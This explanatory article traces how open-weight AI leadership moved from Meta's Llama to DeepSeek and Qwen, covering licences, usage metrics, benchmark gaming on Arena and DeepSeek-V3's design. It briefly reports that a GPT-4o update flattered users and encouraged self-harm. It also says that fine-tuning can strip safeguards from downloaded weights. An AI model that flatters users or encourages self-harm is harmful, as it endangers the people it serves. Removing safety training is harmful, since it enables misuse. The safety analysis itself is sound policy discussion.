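# How the lead in open-weight AI models passed from Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen, and what it means for release restraint

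## What open weights are and how to tell which family leads

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The American company Meta led in open-weight language models until late 2024 with its Llama family. The Chinese company DeepSeek then passed Llama in capability, and Qwen, a family from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, passed it in use. Other Chinese developers have since held the lead at times. These changes matter for AI safety because they bear on release restraint, the policy of withholding a model's weights, delaying them or publishing a weaker version for fear of misuse. How much restraint achieves depends partly on whether another developer publishes a comparable model anyway.

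### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The weights are the numbers in that function, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the result is a set of files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

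The developer of a closed model keeps those files on its own servers or a partner's, and users receive only the answers. Users of an open-weight model can run their own copy, so a hospital or a law firm can keep confidential documents on site. They can also study the model's inner workings, fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, perhaps in a minority language the developer neglected, and share the altered copy. A licence may forbid some of this, but the files work the same even if the user breaks its terms.

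The same access lets people remove safeguards. Some safeguards are outside the model, such as a separate program that screens questions and answers for dangerous content, and anyone running a private copy can leave that program out. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data defeats any safeguard, so tamper-resistant training can at best make removal laborious. Cleverly worded prompts sometimes get past the refusals of closed models too, but their developers can monitor traffic, ban accounts and fix the fault for everyone at once.

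The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that leaving dangerous material out of the training data is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that a developer adds after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. Casper and colleagues read the evidence for this filtering as favourable when it removes whole technical fields, such as weapons-relevant biology, but unfavourable when it targets simple tendencies such as toxic language, which a model easily relearns.

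A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone install it or deleted the copies already on other people's disks. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined users will look for a copy elsewhere.

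A developer therefore has to judge the danger before release. Many developers weigh the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

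People often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully or practically share, but must still describe them fully. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

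Hardly any prominent model meets this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data information the definition requires. Llama fell short on licensing as well, because Meta attached restrictions. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through an online service without handing over the weights. For questions of misuse and recall, the distinction that matters is whether the weights can be downloaded, and "open-weight" describes models whose weights can be, whatever the licence permits.

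### Size, derivatives and distillation

Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, they give both the total and the number active for each token, because the model contains many specialised blocks and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each token. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The total largely determines how much memory the model needs, and so who can afford to host it, while the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be cheap to run for a company with many servers but too large for someone with one graphics card.

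A derivative is a model that someone makes by further training or adapting another developer's released weights, and it inherits the original model's flaws. It may be a complete new set of weights or a small add-on file, called an adapter, that works only with the original.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It requires only the teacher's outputs, so a closed model can serve as a teacher unless its developer prevents it. A single model can also combine both techniques. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. The result is a derivative of Qwen and a student of R1, and its downloads would count as DeepSeek's in a tally by publisher.

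### What a safety framework contains

Several developers have published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and commits the company to a response if a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. The dangers they covered most often were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A typical framework says when the company will test for these and promises tests that draw out the model's full capabilities, so that a weak result isn't mistaken for evidence of safety. It also sets conditions for halting deployment or development, provides for some internal or outside oversight, and explains how the company will revise the policy.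 Not every framework included every element; nine of the twelve, for example, had capability thresholds.

Eleven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to protect the weights from theft. Another usual commitment is to control how people use the model once it is in service. Both depend on the developer holding the only copy. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer protect them from theft and loses most of its control over how the model is used, so its framework has to rely on the tests it runs before release and on whatever safeguards survive in the weights.

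### Four ways to measure who leads

**Scores.** Tests are the most direct measure of capability, and benchmark indexes combine results from many standard tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, drew on 39 benchmarks in its 2025 form. A single number hides how much a model's performance varies between tasks. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered a ranking for website code in first place but trailed Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 by 92 points on expert-graded professional work. Developers themselves had run most of the tests in that comparison.

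Human-preference scores come from votes. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

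P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%.

The method assumes that the published ratings are an unbiased sample, but some developers have been able to choose which ratings are published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that Arena had let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Ratings depend partly on chance, so the best of ten will look stronger than it is. In the study's simulation, testing ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points, enough to make a model appear to win 64% of its contests against an equal. The study also reports, in a passage quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), that Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones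 and removed fewer of them. Arena now limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), but that rule alone would not stop a company from testing ten variants and releasing one.

Close rankings are also fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports this effect and cites related work in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million reordered the top places. A change of method can matter as much as a new model. When Arena began to correct for style by default in May 2025, Lambert and Brand (2026) had to shift all earlier scores by 59.2 points in *The ATOM Report*, a study of who uses open models. Small gaps on Arena are therefore weak evidence of which family is ahead, but a lead that lasts for months and also appears on benchmark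 indexes is decent evidence.

**Downloads.** Most download counts come from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for only one or a few marker files, by default a short configuration file, to avoid counting a model with many files many times. Every request for a marker file adds one to the total, including a type of request that asks only for information about the file and doesn't transfer it. The total can therefore rise without anyone downloading the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* notes that the site also doesn't merge repeat requests from one person.

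Download counts can overstate or understate use. Software teams test their programs automatically, often many times a day, and each test may download a model again. A bank that copies a model to its own servers for 50,000 employees to use may count as one download. The counts also exclude downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

Small models gain most from this. They are cheap to run and convenient for testing, and in the sample of about 1,500 language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for roughly three quarters of all downloads. A family with many small members can therefore lead the table without having any of the strongest models. To correct for size, the two authors propose a Relative Adoption Metric:

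RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t).

Here D is the number of downloads model m has t days after release, and C₁₀ is the number the tenth-ranked model in the same size class b had at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with 500,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its class, so it scored 4.8. The larger GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about 20 at the same age, a much stronger result for its size. The metric makes comparisons between sizes fairer, but every fault in the download counts also affects the scores.

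Counting derivatives shows which weights other developers choose to build on. When people upload an adapted model to Hugging Face, they can add a tag naming its parent, and researchers count these tags. Totals depend heavily on which models are included. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives the Qwen family more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 if every model that mentions Qwen in its tags is included. Lambert and Brand leave out repackaged copies of the same model and anything with five or fewer downloads, but still attribute a June 2024 spike in their data mostly to spam. An abandoned experiment can count as much as a medical model in daily use. Companies that adapt a model for themselves seldom have a reason to upload it, so most of their work isn't counted.

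**Token share** is the portion of the text passing through a hosting service that goes to a given model or family. It comes closest to measuring actual use, since tokens are counted only when somebody sends a request. The usual source is OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of open and closed models through one connection. OpenRouter adds up the tokens in users' prompts and the models' replies. It cautions that the totals measure neither users nor spending, and that some models use more tokens than others for the same work. Price also distorts the totals. In one week of late October 2026, token use of a free version of a model from the Chinese company MiniMax rose more than tenfold, moving it to fourth place.

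OpenRouter's traffic also represents only a particular part of the market. In *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) call the data representative but acknowledge that some use elsewhere is missing. The gap is probably larger than that suggests, because OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch easily between models, and its data exclude companies that run Llama on their own machines and consumers who use DeepSeek's own app. Some published series cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so a family whose traffic is spread over many versions can show a share of zero even when thousands of people use it.

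A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose the Alder family has three small models, and the Birch family has one mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters. Two thousand software teams each run automated tests 100 times a day, and every run downloads the smallest Alder model. This produces 6 million downloads in a 30-day month, though hardly anyone reads the output. Three thousand students and hobbyists also retrain an Alder model on a single graphics card and upload the result. Birch is too big for them to retrain this way, so it has only a few dozen derivatives. It gets 50,000 downloads, but twenty of those are by hosting companies, which process 10 trillion tokens with it for their customers, compared with half a trillion with Alder. Alder leads by 120 to 1 in downloads, while Birch leads by 20 to 1 in tokens and very likely has better test scores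 too, because it is far larger.

Whether Qwen or DeepSeek leads depends on the measure. In the year to November 2025, OpenRouter's users put 14.37 trillion tokens through DeepSeek's models and 5.59 trillion through Qwen's, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, while Qwen was far ahead in downloads. Someone worried about misuse has reason to look first at capability scores, since a single attacker needs only one copy of the most capable model. Downloads and derivative models are better evidence of whose models and safeguards other developers are building on.

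## Llama's lead, from 2023 to the summer of 2024

On 24 February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented them as a way for researchers without large computing facilities to study the technology.

Meta designed the models to reduce the cost of running them. Researchers at DeepMind had worked out in 2022 how best to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLaMA* that this ignores the cost of running the model after training. A smaller model trained for longer can reach the same quality and be cheaper to run. Under DeepMind's rule, a 10-billion-parameter model should be trained on about 200 billion tokens, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

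The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most of the paper's tests, and it ran on a single graphics card. The largest LLaMA roughly matched PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, but scored a few points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Training the largest LLaMA took about three weeks on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips.

### The leak

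The licence for LLaMA's weights allowed only research, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and Meta approved applicants case by case. A week after the release, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a method of sharing files in pieces between users without a central server. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, somebody also asked Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process but defended its strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

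Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. Meta's terms restrained only people who were willing to obey them. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Stanford University researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

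Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought Meta also had a commercial motive, which was to distinguish itself from its competitors through open access. He expected more such releases while methods for assessing the dangers lagged behind. Restricted sharing depends on every recipient keeping the files private, and Meta had sent LLaMA to too many people for that to be likely.

### Llama 2 and its licence

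Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and let businesses use the weights. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, with a chat version of each. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but delayed its release because there had not been time to red-team it properly (attack it in search of harmful behaviour). The delay was release restraint on a small scale, since the larger 70-billion model came out on schedule.

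The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 on MMLU, close to the 70.0 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but it was well behind GPT-3.5 in programming. GPT-4, then the best closed model, scored 86.4 on MMLU.

Meta charged nothing for Llama 2, but the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* restricted its use. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. A start-up that passed 700 million later would not need to ask, so the clause affected only companies that were already that large. Fortune (2023) thought the clause fit oddly with the announcement by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that open source drives innovation. The license also prohibited using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, which ruled out distillation into a competitor's model. An acceptable-use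 policy banned many uses, including weapons development, malware and fraud.

### Mistral's months in front

Llama 2 soon had a European competitor in Mistral AI. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, had left Meta and co-founded the company in Paris. It published Mistral 7B in September 2023 and Mixtral 8x7B in December. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model with 46.7 billion parameters, according to *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025). It can take in 32,000 tokens at once, about eight times as many as Llama 2.

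Lambert and Brand found that Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama's share had been 25% the month before. The counts don't show why developers preferred Mistral, but the licence probably helped. Mistral used Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no limit on users and no ban on training other models. Mistral 7B was also small enough for hobbyists to retrain cheaply. The data start in November 2023, so they miss the months after the leak, when LLaMA was the usual starting point.

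Meta regained the lead with Llama 3, released in April 2024 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July, with improved versions of both and a new 405-billion-parameter model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the improved 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 40.2 for Mistral 7B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 51.9 and Mistral 7B scored 13.0.

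### How Meta built Llama 3.1 405B

The 405-billion-parameter model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter to process every token. Meta considered a mixture-of-experts design but expected a dense one to train more stably. The model has 126 layers, represents each token within them as a list of 16,384 numbers, and accepts up to 128,000 tokens at a time.

Meta chose the model's size by extrapolating from smaller ones. It trained a series of small models on budgets of up to 10^22 arithmetic operations to find the best balance of model size and training text at each budget. The best number of training tokens grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.53. Extending the trend to the planned budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly 4,000 times the largest experiment, gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Small departures from the optimum made little difference to performance, so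 Meta settled on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

A standard approximation connects these figures. Training a dense model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so

C ≈ 6ND = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. That is almost 50 times the computation that went into the largest Llama 2.

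Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's information page for the smallest model, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists a total of 30.84 million chip-hours for the largest, equivalent to about eleven weeks on the full set. In one 54-day period, training stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of the unexpected ones had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Automatic systems handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to step in heavily only three times. Useful training filled more than 90% of the period. Midday heat changed the training speed by 1 to 2%.

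Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, observed that very few people discuss the practical problems of running 16,000 such chips together. Meta was therefore giving other developers engineering knowledge as well as weights. Meta also tested the model for dangerous uplift in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons before releasing it.

### How close it came to the closed frontier

Meta compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest closed models in its tests. These are some of the results, in per cent:

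| Test | Subject | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many fields | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
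| Nexus | Using software tools | 58.7 | 56.1 | 45.7 |

Llama beat GPT-4o on nine of the sixteen tests in Meta's summary. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of the fifteen for which both had scores, and tied on one. But Claude was clearly ahead on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two of the harder tests. Meta chose the tests, so winning a narrow majority of them is weak evidence that Llama was better.

Its human comparisons had similar results. Meta collected about 7,000 prompts, kept them from the teams building the model, and asked people which of two answers they preferred. Llama did about as well as the January 2024 version of GPT-4. Results against the two newer closed models were mixed, and Llama trailed Claude in coding and reasoning.

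Outsiders broadly agreed on release day. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, thought the model was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model ecosystem*, placed it in the range of GPT-4o and the slightly older Claude 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, saw little reason for anyone using a chat site or a paid online service to choose it over a closed model, although he granted that having one's own copy had cost and privacy advantages.

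Few people could make use of that advantage directly. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on the eight chips in one of Meta's servers. But a smaller company could rent access to the model and train a smaller model on its outputs, because Meta had changed the licence. Mitchell (2024) compared the two licences in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* and found that Meta had dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models. The new licence keeps the 700-million-user clause and requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

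### Zuckerberg's case for open release

Zuckerberg published an open letter with the release, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". AFP, in *What you need to know about Meta's open-source AI* (2024), called him an unexpected evangelist for the cause. He used the term "open source" even though the Open Source Initiative had rejected it for Llama 2 a year earlier, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI* recalled. His argument has these premises:

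1. Open platforms tend to win in the long run. Large companies once sold their own closed versions of the Unix operating system, but the industry moved to Linux, which anyone could modify and which many developers improved.
2. Meta must not depend on a competitor's AI. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and a closed model from a rival could put it in the same position.
3. Competition among developers is so strong that no single model gives its owner a large, lasting advantage. Publishing one therefore gives rivals little.
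4. Meta doesn't sell access to its models. Open release doesn't undercut its revenue as it would for OpenAI or Anthropic.
5. Closing American models would not keep them from China. The files are small enough to carry on a portable drive, China is good at espionage, and most technology companies have weak defences. Secrecy would mainly shut out start-ups, universities and American allies.
6. Open models are safer overall. More people can inspect them, and large institutions with more computing power can use them to check smaller bad actors.

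He concluded that open release was good for Meta and for the world, but for different reasons. His reasons about dependence and revenue explain why Meta could afford to release its models openly when its closed rivals could not. They hold only while Meta makes its money from something other than selling access to its models. If it began to sell access, free copies would compete with its own product.

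The premise about China is weaker. A thief needs skill and luck to steal a closed model, and has good reason not to share it. Publishing a model gives every Chinese company the files on the first day, along with a detailed account of how to train the next one. The LLaMA leak shows how badly secrecy can fail, but it happened after Meta gave the files to outside researchers. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers has a much better chance of protecting them.

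Zuckerberg gave little attention to the possibility that Chinese companies would train comparable models and publish them, which was a stronger reason to doubt that American secrecy would hold China back. If rivals soon catch up, as he assumed, Meta loses little by publishing a model, but withholding a dangerous one also protects the world only until somebody else releases a comparable one.

### Who could afford to compete

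Many people in the industry then assumed that very few companies could train such a model, let alone give it away. Touvron and colleagues had written in the Llama 2 paper that the computing power required limited development to a few players. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in the summer of 2024 that current models cost about $100 million to train and that some then in training cost closer to $1 billion. He thought training runs costing $10 billion or even $100 billion might follow within about three years.

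Llama's figures fitted this view. At an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the 30.84 million chip-hours used to train the 405-billion-parameter model would cost between $62 million and $93 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Nvidia, also very rich, had published a dense model of similar size, Nemotron 4 340B, but it scored only 41.1 on MATH, against Llama's 73.8. If costs kept rising as Amodei expected, the future of capable open-weight models seemed to depend heavily on Meta's willingness to pay for them.

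That same July, Mistral, a far smaller company, published the weights of Mistral Large, a 123-billion-parameter model, for research use only. This was one piece of evidence against the belief that competing at this level had to be expensive, but the belief lasted until December, when DeepSeek-V3 joined the leading models using a fraction of Llama's computation.

### The peak

In August 2024 Llama was the base for 44% of new derivatives, its highest share in Lambert and Brand's data. Meta's reputation for capability had come from its largest model, but most users chose the small ones. By May 2026 people had downloaded the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 about 152 million times, compared with about 4 million for the chat version of the 405-billion-parameter model. Llama's share of new derivatives began to fall after August 2024, but it led in total downloads until Qwen passed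 it in September 2025.

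## How Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 overtook Llama

Between September 2024 and January 2025, three Chinese releases ended Llama's lead in capability. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 came close to Llama 3.1 405B with a model less than a fifth the size. DeepSeek-V3 then passed Llama with roughly a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek-R1, built on V3, came close to o1, a closed OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering.

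### Qwen2.5 and its range of sizes

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. Its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes seven dense open-weight models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each came as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as a version trained to follow instructions. Alibaba also published compressed copies that need less memory. It did not release the weights of two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, and instead sold access to them through its cloud service.

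Qwen2.5's training text grew to 18 trillion tokens, from 7 trillion for Qwen2. Alibaba used Qwen2 models to score documents for quality and sort them by subject. Shopping, social media and entertainment made up too much of the web text, often in repetitive or machine-written form, so Alibaba cut their share and raised that of science and technology. It added text collected for its specialised mathematics and programming models. It also used two Qwen2 models to write new material, and other models to filter out the poor results.

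In Alibaba's own tests, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model beat Llama 3.1 405B on seven of thirteen benchmarks. It led by 83.1 to 73.8 on MATH but trailed by 71.1 to 73.3 on MMLU-Pro. Its lead on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, was one of its largest but looks unreliable. Alibaba reported 55.5 for Qwen and 41.6 for Llama on problems from May 2023 to September 2024. When DeepSeek tested both models on problems from August to November 2024, Qwen led by only 31.1 to 28.4 with written-out reasoning and trailed slightly without it. Qwen may have seen some of the older problems in training, although the two companies' test methods could also explain part of the difference.

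Lambert and Brand call Qwen2.5 a pivotal release because it began Qwen's rise as a base for derivative models. Its range of sizes probably helped. At two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card, while the 72-billion model needs about 145 gigabytes before any training starts. Someone with a new dataset could quickly try it on the half-billion model, then repeat the work on the largest model their hardware allowed. All seven sizes share one vocabulary, so little else had to change. Meta's Llama 3.2 added text models of 1 and 3 billion parameters that same month, but Meta had no text-only model between 8 and 70 billion.

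The small Qwen models were also good for their size. The 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 75.5 on MATH, against 51.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Five of the seven sizes also had an attractive licence, Apache 2.0, which let a company sell a derivative under any name it liked. Meta's licence did not allow this. Of the other two sizes, the 3-billion model had a research licence and the 72-billion model had Alibaba's own licence. Counts of derivatives can't show which of these advantages mattered most.

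### How DeepSeek-V3 chooses its experts

DeepSeek published a large mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V2, in May 2024. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes it as the strongest open-weight model of its kind at the time. DeepSeek-V3 followed in December. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, up from 236 billion in V2, but the number active for each token rose only from 21 to 37 billion.

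Each token passes through 61 layers. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek replaced the usual single feed-forward block with 257 small ones, the experts. One shared expert processes every token, which lets it learn general patterns. A router picks eight of the other 256 for each token, as follows:

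1. Each expert i has a learned list of numbers, e_i. The router compares it with the token's current representation, u, to get a score between 0 and 1: s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i).
2. The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights g_i that add up to 1.
4. The layer's output is u + E_shared(u) + Σ g_i E_i(u), where E_i(u) is the result from expert i and the sum covers the eight selected experts.

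If the router chose only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their outputs would get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, based on the published dimensions. Together the experts hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only nine of the 257 experts in any layer.

This design requires a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and sending tokens between them took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's chips made this worse, because the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, has slower links between chips. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four servers, and wrote software that transmits one batch of data while the chips compute another.

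### Keeping the experts evenly busy

Early in training, a router can start sending most tokens to the same few experts. Those experts then improve fastest and receive even more tokens, while the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text.

DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, b_i. The router selects the eight experts with the highest values of s_i + b_i, but calculates their weights from the score s_i alone. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. For example, the router would choose an expert with a score of 0.57 and no bias over an overloaded one with a score of 0.60 and a bias of −0.05.

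DeepSeek tested this method against the usual penalty in a model with 229 billion parameters. The method raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the MMLU score from 68.3 to 67.2. Further experiments on small models suggest that the bias itself isn't the reason for the gain, since a penalty that measured balance over a whole batch of text, instead of within each passage, worked just as well. Both methods let experts specialise, because a passage of code can go mostly to experts that are good at code.

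### Compressed attention memory

When a transformer generates text, its attention steps need two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Software stores these lists to avoid recomputing them, and in long conversations they can need more memory than the chips have. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, and each head's key and value contain 128 numbers apiece. An ordinary design would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

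In each layer, DeepSeek-V3 multiplies each token's representation by a learned matrix that shrinks it to 512 numbers, and stores those with 64 more that encode the token's position. Other learned matrices rebuild the keys and values when the model needs them. Storing 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768 reduces the memory for a full context of 128,000 tokens from about 512 gigabytes to about 9, at two bytes per number. The saving depends on which older design is used for comparison, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts it at up to 93.3%. The main benefit is that the model is cheaper to run after training, because each chip can serve more users at once.

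### Training with eight-bit numbers

Developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. But an 8-bit format covers only a narrow range of values. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest fits, and a single extreme value can then make many small ones round to zero.

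DeepSeek used a separate scale for every group of 128 numbers in the data passing through the model and for every 128-by-128 block of weights, so an extreme value reduces precision only within its own group or block. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, and the error reached nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. It also kept sensitive parts, such as the router and the attention step, at higher precision. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

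DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll V3, a mixture-of-experts model, back to an earlier saved copy during training. Meta had worried that models of this kind would be unstable to train.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in about eight weeks. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the context to 128,000 tokens took 119,000 chip-hours, and the later training that turned the base model into a chat model took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

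The $5.576 million is the price of repeating V3's final training run for someone who already knows exactly how to do it. DeepSeek says the figure leaves out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. Because the figure is based on the price of renting chips, it also omits salaries and the money needed to buy and house the chips. DeepSeek also lists no cost for an internal version of R1, which wrote many of the reasoning examples in V3's chat training.

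That figure can therefore be fairly compared with the cost of Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip-hours, which would be about $62 million at the same rental rate and would leave out the same kinds of expense. Comparing it with the budget of an entire AI company is misleading.

### A tenth of the computation

The rule C ≈ 6ND, which gave about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, also works for mixture-of-experts models if N counts only the active parameters, as in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data. With DeepSeek's published figures for V3, the result is:

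C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 9% of Llama's total. Both models trained on similar amounts of text, so nearly all of the difference comes from the active parameters, of which Llama has eleven times as many. Meta also used about eleven times as many chip-hours, so by this estimate both companies got about 1.2 × 10^18 operations out of each chip-hour. DeepSeek therefore saved chip-hours by needing fewer operations. Its 8-bit arithmetic didn't give it more operations per chip-hour than Meta got from 16-bit arithmetic, probably because communication between experts used up the gain.

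The quality of the result still needs explaining. DeepSeek tested both base models, before any chat training:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B base | DeepSeek-V3 base |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH | 49.0 | 61.6 |
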